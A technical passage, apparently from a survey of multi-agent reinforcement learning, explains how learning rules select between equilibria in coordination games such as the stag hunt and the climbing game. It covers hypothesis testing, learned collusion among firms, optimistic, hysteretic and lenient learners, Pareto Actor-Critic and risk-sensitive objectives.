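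An agent whose belief passes the test usually keeps it, but with probability ξ^f(u) it explores by drawing a new belief. Here u is the payoff the agent expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a small positive number. The tests eliminate outcomes that are not close to an equilibrium, because at least one agent in each such outcome has a wrong belief. Exploration then determines which equilibrium lasts, because agents that expect lower payoffs explore more often.

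Yang and Wu use the running stag hunt as an example, with f(u) = u. Leaving stag has resistance 4 and leaving hare has resistance 3, so the rule selects stag. With ξ = 0.1, an agent that passes the test explores one time in 10,000 at stag and one time in 1,000 at hare. These resistances depend on the agents' payoffs at each equilibrium, whereas those in log-linear learning depend on what an agent loses by switching alone. If a lone hunter got −6 instead of 0, the resistance to leaving hare would rise from 3 to 9 under log-linear learning, but the resistances here would stay at 4 and 3.

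| Rule | What each agent must observe | Cost of leaving stag | Cost of leaving hare | Selected in the running game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | What each action would pay against the partner's last action | 1 | 3 | hare |
| Marden rule, original | Its own payoff | c | c + 0.6 | hare |
| Marden rule, reacting to any change of action | Both agents' actions and its own payoff | c | c | stag, which is easier to settle into |
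| Hypothesis testing | The partner's actions | 4 | 3 | stag |

If the agents earn different amounts, the one with the lowest f(u) is the most likely to explore. The rule therefore selects the equilibrium where the lowest f(u) is as high as possible. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two players want to go out together. The first gets 2 at the opera and 1 at the football, the second gets 1 and 2, and both get 0 if they go separately. With f(u) = u for both, opera and football are equally stable. If the second player uses f(u) = u − 0.1 instead, it explores slightly more and only football, which it prefers, remains stable, so a player can gain by being harder to satisfy.

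None of these rules determines which side of the road two drivers will choose. The left and right equilibria are equally hard to leave, so both are stochastically stable, and separate pairs of drivers can still settle on different sides.

### Collusion between firms

In October 2026, Wang and Wu extended hypothesis testing to games that continue indefinitely and in which later rewards count for less. Each agent now has beliefs about what the others do in every situation, and may see only noisy signals of their actions. The rule again favours the agent with the lowest f(u), where u is now its expected long-run reward.

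Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and two firms have no costs. If they play once, each firm produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, but either could then raise its profit to 20 by producing 4.

Firms that meet repeatedly and remember recent output can discourage overproduction by going back to 4 for a while after it happens. Each round of punishment costs the cheating firm 2, so two rounds outweigh its gain of 2 if it cares enough about future profits. Restricting output is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so is always producing 4, the competitive equilibrium. Firms that earn 16 explore more than firms that earn 18, so the competitive equilibrium is easier to leave.

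Wang and Wu prove a general version of this result. If memory is long enough, firms are patient enough and their signals are accurate enough, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. In these outcomes, even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If firms have identical costs and equal outputs can maximise joint profit, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer memory never lowers the smallest profit that firms expect at the selected outcome.

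Earlier simulations showed that Q-learning can sustain collusion. The new theorem suggests why collusion might persist even if no firm communicates with its rivals or tries to maximise joint profit. Each firm only has to change its behaviour less often when it earns more, which is an ordinary way to run a business. A regulator would miss this kind of collusion if it looked only for agreements between firms or for software written to collude.

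Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable", but only under this learning rule and these conditions. Their firms also need a model of the market, must start and end their epochs together, and must restart the game many times to test beliefs about the opening rounds. The number of possible histories is another obstacle. If each firm in the example can produce any whole number of units from 0 to 6, there are 2,401 histories of two rounds and about 80 quadrillion of ten. The theorem shows how collusion could arise without intent, but it doesn't establish that current pricing software behaves this way.

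### Waiting times and neural networks

Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on how many rounds log-linear learning needs to get close to the highest potential in general potential games. The bound grows polynomially as the allowed gap shrinks, but exponentially with the number of players. Finding the highest potential is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known for every game. If the players are interchangeable, the bound is also polynomial in the number of players.

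These bounds can far exceed the number of rounds a particular game needs. The theorem requires at least four actions, so suppose each agent in the running game has two equivalent ways to hunt stag and two to take hare. With payoffs divided by 4 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰ rounds. At the temperature used in that calculation, agents that start at stag reach hare after about 25 rounds on average.

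But the rules that select stag can be very slow. When joint hare has a payoff of 2.9, the original Marden rule favours stag over hare by odds of roughly ε^(−0.44). Odds of 100 to 1 therefore require an ε of about 0.00003, and each content agent then experiments less than once in a billion rounds.

Hypothesis testing needs long epochs as well as rare exploration. If ξ is 0.1 and agents must detect beliefs that are wrong by 0.05 more than the tolerance, Yang and Wu's formula requires over 30,000 rounds per epoch. Even if both agents test after every epoch, a pair playing hare waits about 15 million rounds on average before either explores.

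Agents also have to cope with noisy payoffs. Maddux and colleagues show that log-linear learning tolerates small payoff errors. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a content-and-discontent rule can still select the outcome with the highest total payoff when random disturbances affect the game, provided the game is interdependent.

None of these proofs covers neural networks. They rely on a finite list of learning states and on how unlikely each move between them is, and a network has far too many possible weights to list. Even for tabular learners, Zhang and colleagues prove only what happens in the limit, and their proof requires the critic's values to converge to the correct ones. A network critic with a lasting error would give the actor the payoffs of a slightly different game. That could change which equilibrium is selected, just as lowering the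 payoff for joint hare from 3 to 2.9 makes the original Marden rule select stag.

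## Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

In the running stag hunt example, hare is the better choice against a partner that chooses at random. Most partners choose nearly at random early in training, so the agent learns to take hare before it can find out how a trained partner would behave. This is called relative overgeneralisation, where an agent prefers a mediocre action because it does tolerably against an exploring partner, while the best joint action looks bad. The oldest remedies make agents optimistic by giving bad results less weight than good ones.

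### The climbing game

The standard test is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents do best when they both choose A. But if the partner picks each action equally often, the agent choosing the row earns −6.3 on average from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. The agent choosing the column earns −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. A therefore looks much worse than C to both agents.

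Claus and Boutilier trained two Q-learners on this game while slowly lowering the exploration temperature. The agents first settled on joint C, which pays 5 and isn't an equilibrium. The row agent then learned to switch to B for a payoff of 6, after which the column agent also switched to B, raising the payoff to 7. They stayed at joint B because an agent that tries A while its partner plays B gets −30. Against a partner that mixes only A and B, A is the best action only if the partner plays A more than 73% of the time.

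Agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every pair of actions did little better. They learned that the reward was 11 when both chose A, but they still weighted each reward by how often the partner had chosen the action needed to get it.

Wei and Luke (2016) point out in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that relative overgeneralisation in common-payoff games needs at least three actions per agent. Suppose there are only two actions, with payoffs a for the better match, d for the worse match, and b and c for the two mismatches. The better action looks worse to the row agent if a + b < c + d, and to the column agent if a + c < b + d. Adding these inequalities gives a < d, which contradicts a being the better payoff, so the better action cannot look worse to both agents. The running stag hunt example needs only two actions because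 a lone hunter and its partner get different payoffs.

### Keeping only the best result

Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced distributed Q-learning in 2000. In a one-shot game, an agent that takes action a and receives reward r updates its estimate by

Q(a) ← max{Q(a), r}.

Estimates can rise but never fall. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates reach 11, 7 and 5, and the column agent's reach 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A once they have tried it together. If they explore at random, the chance that they haven't tried it together within 50 rounds is 0.3%. In the running stag hunt, the estimates reach 4 for stag and 3 for hare.

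If an agent's starting estimates are higher than every reward in the game, it learns nothing from the rewards it receives. Wei and Luke therefore normally start their own optimistic learner at the lowest possible reward.

This optimism can't help two drivers choose a side of the road, so Lauer and Riedmiller added a rule that an agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. If the drivers first match on the left, both drivers' estimates for left rise to 1 in the same round, and both adopt it. A later match on the right only ties the two estimates, so they stay on the left. Each pair settles on one side this way, but different pairs may settle on different sides.

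*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) states that distributed Q-learning with this rule eventually finds the best joint policy in common-payoff problems where every agent sees the full state and nothing is random.

### Counting how often the best result occurs

Frequency-maximum Q-learning, or FMQ, keeps ordinary average estimates but adds a bonus when the agent chooses an action:

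score(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × R(a).

R(a) is the highest reward action a has earned, F(a) is the share of times it earned that reward, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 10 and a random partner in the climbing game, the row agent's scores are 30.3 for A, 17.7 for B and 18.3 for C. Both agents prefer A if c is above 6.

The bonus does not change the threshold in the running stag hunt. If the partner hunts with probability p, the score for hunting is 4p + 4pc and the score for hare is 3 + 3c. These are equal at p = 0.75 for every value of c. Hare receives the full bonus because it earns its highest reward every time, unlike C in the climbing game, which does so only when the partner makes the right choice.

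### Reducing or ignoring bad surprises

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a smaller learning rate for bad surprises:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r > Q(a),

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) otherwise, with β < α.

Write κ for β/α. At κ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at κ = 0 bad surprises have no effect. With small steps, the estimate settles where the upward and downward changes balance. For hunting stag, this means p(4 − Q) = κ(1 − p)Q, so

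Q = 4p / (p + κ(1 − p)).

Hare always pays 3, so its estimate settles at 3. The stag and hare estimates are equal at p = 3κ/(1 + 3κ), which replaces the usual indifference threshold of 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 at κ = 1/3 and 0.23 at κ = 0.1. Agents that start out choosing almost at random therefore prefer stag if κ is below 1/3. By the same calculation, both agents in the climbing game prefer A against a random partner only if κ is below 1/7.

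Lenient learning, which Liviu Panait and colleagues adapted from evolutionary algorithms, ignores most bad surprises at first and takes them more seriously with experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which the agent multiplies by 0.995 whenever it takes that action. A reward below the current estimate changes the estimate only with probability

1 − exp(−1/(θT)),

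where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With their default values, T starts at 50 and θ is 1. The agent then uses 2% of bad results at first, half of them after about 700 uses of the action, and 99% after about 1,100. On average, using a share of bad results has the same effect as setting κ to that share. The threshold in the running stag hunt therefore rises from about 0.06 towards 0.75 as leniency fades. Agents that hunt together reliably by then will continue to do so.

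Leniency works only if it lasts longer than exploration. Wei and Luke's agents stop exploring when their average temperature falls below 2, after about 640 uses of each action. With θ = 1, they are by then learning from 39% of bad results, far above the climbing game's limit of one seventh with a random partner. Wei and Luke tuned θ to 10,000,000 for this game. With that value, agents ignore almost all bad results until long after exploration stops, and don't learn from half of them until they have used the action about 3,900 times.

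### When rewards are random

Optimism can cause the opposite error when a good result was luck. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a climbing game in which joint B yields 14 or 0 with equal probability. Joint B still averages 7, so joint A remains the best outcome. The table gives the row agent's estimates or scores against a random partner.

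| Method | A | B, joint B always pays 7 | B, joint B pays 14 or 0 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −6.3 | −5.7 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 11 | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| FMQ, c = 10 | 30.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Hysteretic, κ = 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

Distributed Q-learning now leads both agents to B, where they earn 7 on average instead of 11. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the estimate of 14 can never fall.

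FMQ gives B the same score in both versions because the reward of 14 is twice as large as 7 but occurs half as often. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat say FMQ can distinguish a partner's error from a noisy reward in partly random matrix games. Wei and Luke note that it can still choose wrongly when rewards vary widely.

A hysteretic learner has to avoid both errors with a single parameter, κ. Against a random partner, both agents prefer A only if κ is between about 0.07 and 0.14. Below this range, agents overvalue B because of the rewards of 14, and above it they undervalue A because of the rewards of −30. This calculation is consistent with Wei and Luke's tuned settings, in which the best κ was 0.001 when rewards were fixed and 0.1 in the version with a random joint B.

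Lenient learners can recover from this mistake. If both agents settle on B early, its estimate starts near 14 and falls as they become less lenient towards it. Once they learn from more than 27% of its bad results, the estimate drops below 11 and they turn to A. They have taken A less often, so its temperature is higher and they still ignore most of the −30s they get when one switches before the other. A single temperature for all actions wouldn't give them this protection.

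Wei and Luke compared seven methods on these games, tuning each method for each game. Distributed Q-learning ranked first with fixed rewards, but fifth when only joint B's payoff was random. Their lenient learner ranked fourth and second in those cases, and first when every payoff was random. Ordinary Q-learning ranked sixth in all three cases. Some differences between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant, and no method completely solved the fully random game.

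### What deep networks change

Deep Q-networks train on random samples from a replay memory, which stores the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. In multi-agent training, many of these records are out of date. For example, a record of hunting stag alone from when the partner was still exploring can lower the agent's value estimate for stag long after the partner has learned to hunt it.

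Amato also notes that when each agent samples its own replay memory separately, the agents learn from different episodes, which makes training unstable. Some early researchers got better results by turning replay off. In 2017, Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues combined hysteretic updates with a concurrent memory. Each agent labels its records by episode and time step, and all agents use the same random seeds to choose which records to sample, so they learn from the same moments without sharing their data. The method also uses recurrent networks, which summarise past observations, because each agent may see only part of the situation.

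Leniency is harder to transfer because it depends on how often an agent has taken an action in a given situation, and an agent that sees images may never see exactly the same one twice. In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) trained a network to compress each image into a short code, so that similar images share a temperature. Their lenient deep Q-network stores the current leniency with each record and uses that value whenever it later samples the record.

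The method also lowers temperatures more slowly for the early steps of an episode. Agents pass through the opening positions in every episode, so they could otherwise stop being lenient there before learning what reward those positions lead to.

The task used to test this requires two agents to pick up an object together and carry it to one of two drop zones. The first zone always gives a reward of 0.8. The second gives 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.76. The table shows how often each method learned to use the first zone over 40 runs.

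| Method | Runs that learned the better policy |
|---|---|
| Hysteretic, κ = 0.7 | 42.5% |
| Hysteretic, κ higher near the end of each episode | 77.5% |
| Lenient, ordinary exploration | 75% |
| Lenient, temperature-based exploration with the best settings | 100% |

The balance calculation helps explain the first two results. At κ = 0.7, the estimate for the second zone settles at 0.809, just above the first zone's 0.8. It falls below 0.8 only if κ exceeds 0.75. But in an easier version of the task with fixed rewards, agents with κ = 0.8 needed 529 steps per delivery on average, compared with 37 at κ = 0.7, because some runs never learned to coordinate. The scheduled version sets κ to 0.9 at the end of an episode, where the estimate for the second zone would be 0.775. It sets κ as low as 0.4 earlier in the episode, where the agents have to learn to move together.

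The perfect score came from a search over many settings, and slower cooling added about 1.7 million steps per run. Lenient agents that used the compressed codes still succeeded in 97.5% of runs when noise was added to the images. Other patterns of random reward are harder. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) extended the transport task to several of these, including rare outcomes. Both deep hysteretic and lenient learners coordinated less well on these versions than agents based on a model of human memory.

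### Separating a partner's mistakes from bad luck

Hysteretic and lenient learners treat a bad result the same way whether the partner or chance caused it. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls tried to separate these causes in a firefighting game based on the climbing game. Two agents each collect an explosive, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, which correspond to A, B and C, and then meet at a fire. They receive a reward of 0.8 if both bring explosives, 0.6 if both bring extinguishers and 0.4 if both bring blankets, but −1 if one brings an explosive and the other an extinguisher.

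In this method, an agent keeps a range of acceptable total rewards for each type of equipment. The range begins at the highest reward seen, and its lower end gradually falls. Episodes with rewards below the range don't enter the replay memory, so combining an explosive with an extinguisher barely lowers the estimate for explosives. If joint extinguishers yield 1 or 0 at random, both results can eventually enter the memory, and the agent learns their average.

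Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times per setting. When agents could watch each other collect equipment, hysteretic and lenient learners often reached the best outcome. Watching removes much of the risk, just as an agent in the running stag hunt can safely follow a partner it sees commit to stag. In a layout where the agents could not see each other choose, hysteretic learners with κ = 0.7 or 0.9 reached the best policy only twice across all reward settings. Lenient learners did better, but struggled when every payoff was random. The new method mostly reached joint explosives in both layouts, although a couple of its runs faltered with fully random rewards.

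The method needs a program that recognises which action an episode represents. This was easy here because each agent carried one item. The worst result of successful coordination must also be better than the result of a mismatch. If joint stag hunts sometimes failed and gave a reward of 0, for example, the agent couldn't distinguish those failures from hunting alone.

*Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu and Amato, 2020) removed the need for such a program. Its networks predict a distribution of returns and measure how likely each new result is under it. When a result is worse than expected, the method multiplies the ordinary learning rate by this likelihood or by κ, whichever is larger. A likely bad result therefore changes the estimate more than an unlikely one, which may come from a teammate's exploration. During training, the likelihoods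 were lower when a teammate was exploring than when the agent itself was, which fits this idea.

They compared the method with lenient deep Q-networks on a task where agents earn a reward of 1 for reaching a moving target at the same moment. With four agents, the lenient networks still failed about half the time, while the new method's failure rate fell to zero. With five agents, only the new method learned a useful policy.

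However, this task has no safe option like hunting hare, so it doesn't directly test whether agents can avoid an inefficient equilibrium. The likelihood is also less informative when a partner often makes mistakes. If a partner hunts stag only half the time, the agent will often get a reward of 0 for hunting stag alone, and will give that result a lot of weight.

### Assuming that partners will choose what is best

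An agent that observes its partner's actions during training can learn the average reward for each joint action and then assume that the partner will make the best choice. This makes it optimistic about the partner without overestimating rewards that vary by chance. In the climbing game with random rewards, it would value joint B at its average of 7, not 14, and still choose A.

Claus and Boutilier tried a version of this in 1998. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for deep networks. If G is an agent's expected return, π its policy and ρ its partner's policy, Pareto Actor-Critic trains the agent to maximise

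G(π, ρ⁺), where ρ⁺ is the ρ that maximises G(π, ρ).

A critic network estimates the value of every joint action, and the policy update uses the partner's action with the highest value. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

In the running stag hunt, the agent values stag at 4 and hare at 3 whatever its partner does. Every starting policy that gives stag some probability therefore leads to stag, compared with 12.5% to 20% of starts under the ordinary gradient rules. Exploration no longer favours hare either. With an entropy bonus at temperature T, the agent plays stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), which is always above one half and approaches 1 as T falls. Christianos and colleagues could therefore start with entropy coefficients as high as 20 in their matrix games and reduce them during training.

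Pareto Actor-Critic and an approximation that needs less computation were compared with seven other algorithms, using five seeds each. Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method to reach a best equilibrium in all three matrix games: the climbing game with two agents, a version with three, and the penalty game. In the penalty game, the agents receive the highest reward, 10, when one chooses A and the other chooses C. Both choosing B gives 2, and both choosing C gives −100. Both choosing A also gives −100, instead of the 11 it gives in the climbing game. Friends Q-learning, which makes the same optimistic assumption, solved both climbing games but not the penalty game, because its agents sometimes aimed for different best equilibria and received −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoids this because its agents learn policies that can settle on one of the two.

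It also solved all 21 distinct two-action games in which the agents agree on the best outcome, but 15 of these have only one equilibrium. Two ordinary learners consistently solved all but three of the games. In those three, the indifference threshold is no higher than 0.5, so none is as difficult as the stag hunt used as the running example.

The larger tasks give better evidence. In a foraging game, agents earn 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. With two agents, only Pareto Actor-Critic and its approximation earned clearly more than zero. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic earned close to the maximum of 1, while the approximation earned about 0.6.

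The main limitation of Pareto Actor-Critic is that the agents must agree on which joint policies are best. In the game of opera and football, each player would go to its own favourite event expecting the other to follow, and both would end up alone. The method also assumes that the partner learns in a compatible way. Against a partner that always takes hare, an agent would keep hunting stag and earn 0 instead of 3. Wei and Luke describe a similar weakness in earlier work by Keith Sullivan and colleagues, where FMQ and lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with copies of themselves but struggled with partners using other algorithms.

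The number of joint actions is another obstacle. With ten agents and five actions each, the critic must compare almost two million combinations of the other agents' actions. The approximation avoids this comparison by adding up values for single agents and pairs of agents. It ran on StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, but failed in the three-agent climbing game, where rewards depend on all three agents at once.

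### Optimistic policy gradients

More recent work builds optimism into policy gradient methods. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) modifies MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, by multiplying negative advantages by a factor η. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic expected. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary MAPPO, while η = 0 ignores results worse than the critic expected.

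Suppose two identical agents in the running stag hunt each hunt half the time, so that the average payoff is 2.5. Hunting has an advantage of 1.5 if the partner hunts and −2.5 if it doesn't, while hare has an advantage of 0.5. The average push towards hunting is therefore proportional to

0.5 × 1.5 − η × 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.25 − 1.25η.

The agents move towards stag only if η is below 0.2. At η = 0, identical agents reach stag if they start with a hunting probability above about 0.36, instead of 0.75.

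In the experiments, much milder optimism was sometimes enough. In one Overcooked kitchen, η = 0.8 worked as well as η = 0. But when six agents controlled the joints of a simulated running robot, performance improved steadily as η fell. Greater optimism can make hysteretic deep Q-networks perform worse by inflating their value estimates. Q-learning uses its estimates for later steps to update those for earlier ones, so the errors can build up. The policy gradient method avoids this by training its critic in the ordinary way.

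Optimism can also be limited to exploration. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains separate networks whose estimates rise towards higher returns but do not fall after lower ones. Agents use these estimates to pick promising actions when they explore. Suppose agents in the running stag hunt currently prefer hare, but explore with probability ε and always try stag when they do. Stag is then worth 4ε on average, which is more than hare if ε exceeds 0.75. If the agents instead explore by choosing at random, they choose stag at most half the time, so its average value never exceeds that of hare.

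*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives optimistic policy updates from risk-seeking objectives, which also give good outcomes more weight. But Amato noted in September 2026 that no method has a general guarantee of finding the best equilibrium when agents see only part of the situation. Even for independent Q-learning, researchers don't yet know which conditions ensure that the agents settle at all.

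## Risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives

Optimistic learners come to prefer stag because they give bad results less weight. A risk-seeking objective has a similar effect, but it works by changing what the agent maximises.

A risk-neutral agent maximises its average payoff. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average to reduce the spread of its payoffs, and a risk-seeking agent accepts a lower average for a chance of a high payoff.

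Risk dominance, unlike risk aversion, is a property of an equilibrium and depends only on the payoffs. In the running stag hunt example, a risk-neutral agent takes hare whenever its partner hunts stag less than 75% of the time, because hare then has the higher expected payoff. Agents can therefore settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium without being risk-averse.

### How risk attitude moves the threshold

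The entropic risk measure expresses risk attitude as a single number, β. An agent with this measure values a random payoff R at

V(R) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average. A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking, because the exponential gives high payoffs extra weight. A negative β makes it risk-averse. As β approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary average, and for small β it is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance.

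In the running game, hare always pays 3, so its value is 3 for every β. Hunting pays 4 if the partner hunts, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The two actions have the same value when p exp(4β) + 1 − p = exp(3β), which gives the threshold

p*(β) = (exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(4β) − 1).

Mohammadi and colleagues derive the general version of this formula for two-action coordination games. The table also shows how much of the square of starting policies is certain to lead to each equilibrium if each agent moves towards the action it values more. The rest of the square consists of split starts.

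| β | Threshold | Both agents start above it (stag) | Both agents start below it (hare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.1% | 94% |
| −0.5 | 0.90 | 1% | 81% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 41% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 75% | 2% |

Networks that start with probabilities near 0.5 would therefore go to stag instead of hare if β were comfortably above 0.61.

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every payoff in the running game were ten times larger, the threshold would reach one half at a β of 0.061, so a β that works in one game may be far too strong or too weak in another.

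Risk-sensitive learners also respond to payoff changes that risk-neutral learners ignore. If we again add 100 to both of an agent's payoffs whenever its partner hunts, the threshold with β = 0.1 falls from 0.71 to about 0.0001. Both actions' payoffs now depend heavily on whether the partner hunts, and a risk-seeking agent gives nearly all the weight to the case where it does, in which hunting pays 1 more than hare. With β = −0.1, the same change raises the threshold from 0.79 to over 0.9999.

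### Which equilibrium lasts in a population

Mohammadi and colleagues studied large populations whose members meet at random to play a coordination game. At each step, one randomly chosen agent compares the entropic values of its two actions, given how many agents currently play each. It usually picks the better action but occasionally picks the other by mistake.

In one version, called best response with mutations, all mistakes are equally likely, so the stochastically stable equilibrium is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. With ten risk-neutral agents in the running game, eight must switch to stag by mistake to break up joint hare, while three mistakes are enough to break up joint stag. With β = 1, the numbers are four and seven. By the general theorem, a sufficiently large population selects stag if the threshold is below one half and hare if it is above. In the running game,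 the selected equilibrium therefore changes at a β of about 0.61.

Under logit choice, as in log-linear learning, mistakes that look more costly are rarer. What counts is then how much better one action looks at every mix of the population, added up. Stag wins if the value of hunting, averaged over all p from 0 to 1, is more than 3. For the running game this condition is

4/(1 − exp(−4β)) − 1/β > 3,

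which holds when β is above about 0.90. A population with a β of 0.75 would thus select stag if all mistakes were equally likely, but hare if costly mistakes were rarer.

An action is maximin if its worst payoff is higher than the other action's, as with hare in the stag hunt. When the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ, both versions have a single cutoff. The population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above the cutoff and the maximin equilibrium below it.

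If one equilibrium has both properties, risk attitude makes no difference. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example in which matching on the first action gives each agent 4 and matching on the second gives each agent 2. In a mismatch, the agent playing the first action gets 1 and the other gets 0. The first action has both the better match and the better worst case, and its threshold stays below one half for every β. Changing a lone hunter's payoff could not turn the running game into such a case, because the payoff would have to reach 3, and an agent would then lose nothing by leaving joint hare.

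Partners can also differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose hunters from one population always meet hunters from another population of the same size. Under best response with mutations, the two-population formula implies that they select stag in the running game if their two thresholds add up to less than 1. A population with a β of 1.4 can therefore bring risk-neutral partners to stag. If the partners have a β of −1, the population needs a β of about 3.4 to do the same.

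When two populations prefer different equilibria, a population can make its preferred one more likely by being more risk-seeking. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a game in which the first population gets 7 at one equilibrium and 4 at the other, while the second gets 5 and 6. They ran 250 simulations per setting, with 100 agents in each population. The more risk-seeking the first population was, the more often play ended near the equilibrium where it gets 7. If the second population is risk-neutral, their formula predicts that the outcome switches from one equilibrium to the other when the first population's risk parameter β is about −0.23.

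The result for more than two actions assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. It requires an action whose payoff when players match on it exceeds every payoff the other actions can give. If the margin is δ, any β above (ln 2)/δ guarantees that a large enough population selects that action. The margin is 1 in the running example, so the guarantee holds for β above about 0.69. This threshold is slightly above the true cutoff. The guarantee doesn't apply to the stag hunt with two equally good hunting spots, because neither spot has the higher payoff.

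### Learning the spread of returns

An ordinary Q-network estimates only the average return of each action, which isn't enough to apply a risk attitude. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns, often by outputting many of its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the level that 90% of returns don't exceed. Likelihood quantile networks use these estimates to detect a teammate's exploration, while a risk-seeking agent gives more weight to the upper quantiles.

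Suppose the partner in the running game hunts 60% of the time. The lowest 40% of the quantiles for hunting are 0 and the rest are 4. The average of all the quantiles is 2.4, which is less than the return for hare, but the average of the top half is 4. In general, an agent that averages only the best share α of returns prefers to hunt when its partner's probability of hunting is above a threshold of 0.75α.

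Liu, Guo and Fang (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, and Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, built a method on this idea. The two papers give the method different names but report the same main results, so they count as one study. The agent picks the action with the highest total of

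average return + c₁ × reweighted average + c₂ × spread above the median.

The reweighted average uses Wang's transform, a formula from insurance pricing, to give higher quantiles more weight without discarding the lower ones. Both coefficients shrink during training. The bonuses affect only the choice of action, and the estimates come from the real rewards, so the trained agent ranks actions by their ordinary averages.

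In the running game, suppose the transform's parameter is −1, which makes the agent fairly strongly risk-seeking. An agent that used only the reweighted average would have a threshold of 0.37. With c₁ = 1 and no bonus for spread, the threshold is about 0.60. It rises back to 0.75 as the bonus fades, much as it does when a lenient learner becomes less lenient.

Liu and Fang tested the method on a harsher stag hunt, in which agents played ten rounds and could see what happened in the previous round. The reward was 2 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting hare and −10 for hunting stag alone, which gives a one-round threshold of 0.92. Their agents learned to hunt stag together in all five seeds, and no other method did so reliably. One of the methods that failed was also distributional and risk-seeking, but it oversampled the high quantiles instead of adding a bonus, so risk-seeking alone was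 not enough.

They also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using two grid games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents get 5 each for catching a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 10, and apples are worth 2. The second game, Escalation, rewards agents for repeatedly stepping on a moving light together. Without the risk-seeking bonus, agents learned more slowly, earned less and varied more between runs. Replacing Wang's transform with an average over only the best returns also hurt performance.

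These agents are vulnerable to partners who don't cooperate. With such a partner, trained by another method, the basic version scored −100 over ten rounds of the stag hunt, the worst possible score. The full version also trains its network to predict the partner's actions and continues this training after deployment, when it no longer receives rewards. It scored 0.65, a large improvement but still less than the 10 it would have earned by always taking hare. In Monster-Hunt, prediction improved the score with such a partner only from −15.0 to −12.1.

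A simple risk-seeking objective also treats luck in the environment just like uncertainty about the partner. Suppose that hare in the running game yields 6 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 3. An agent with a β of 0.61 values this lottery at 4.9. It would choose the lottery even beside a partner that always hunts, although joint hunting yields 4 for certain. An objective meant to encourage coordination could therefore lead agents to stop hunting together.

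### Risk aversion as protection

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* keeps separate risk terms for the partner and the environment, and uses both to make agents cautious. An entropic risk-averse agent behaves as if an adversary could change its partner's policy, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. With β = −1, the value of hunting in the running game equals the minimum over q of

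4q + KL(q, p),

where p is the partner's true probability of hunting, q is the adversary's replacement and KL is a standard measure of the difference between them. If the partner hunts 90% of the time, the minimum is at q = 0.14, and hunting is worth 2.15 instead of 3.6. The agent takes hare, which such an adversary cannot affect.

The method combines this caution with noisy choices, as in a quantal response equilibrium. With enough caution and noise, there is only one equilibrium, so small errors in the estimated payoffs change the policy only slightly. A method that recomputes Nash equilibria during training has no such guarantee. In a game where players receive 1 for matching on one action and slightly more or less than 1 for matching on the other, a tiny error can change which equilibrium such a method selects.

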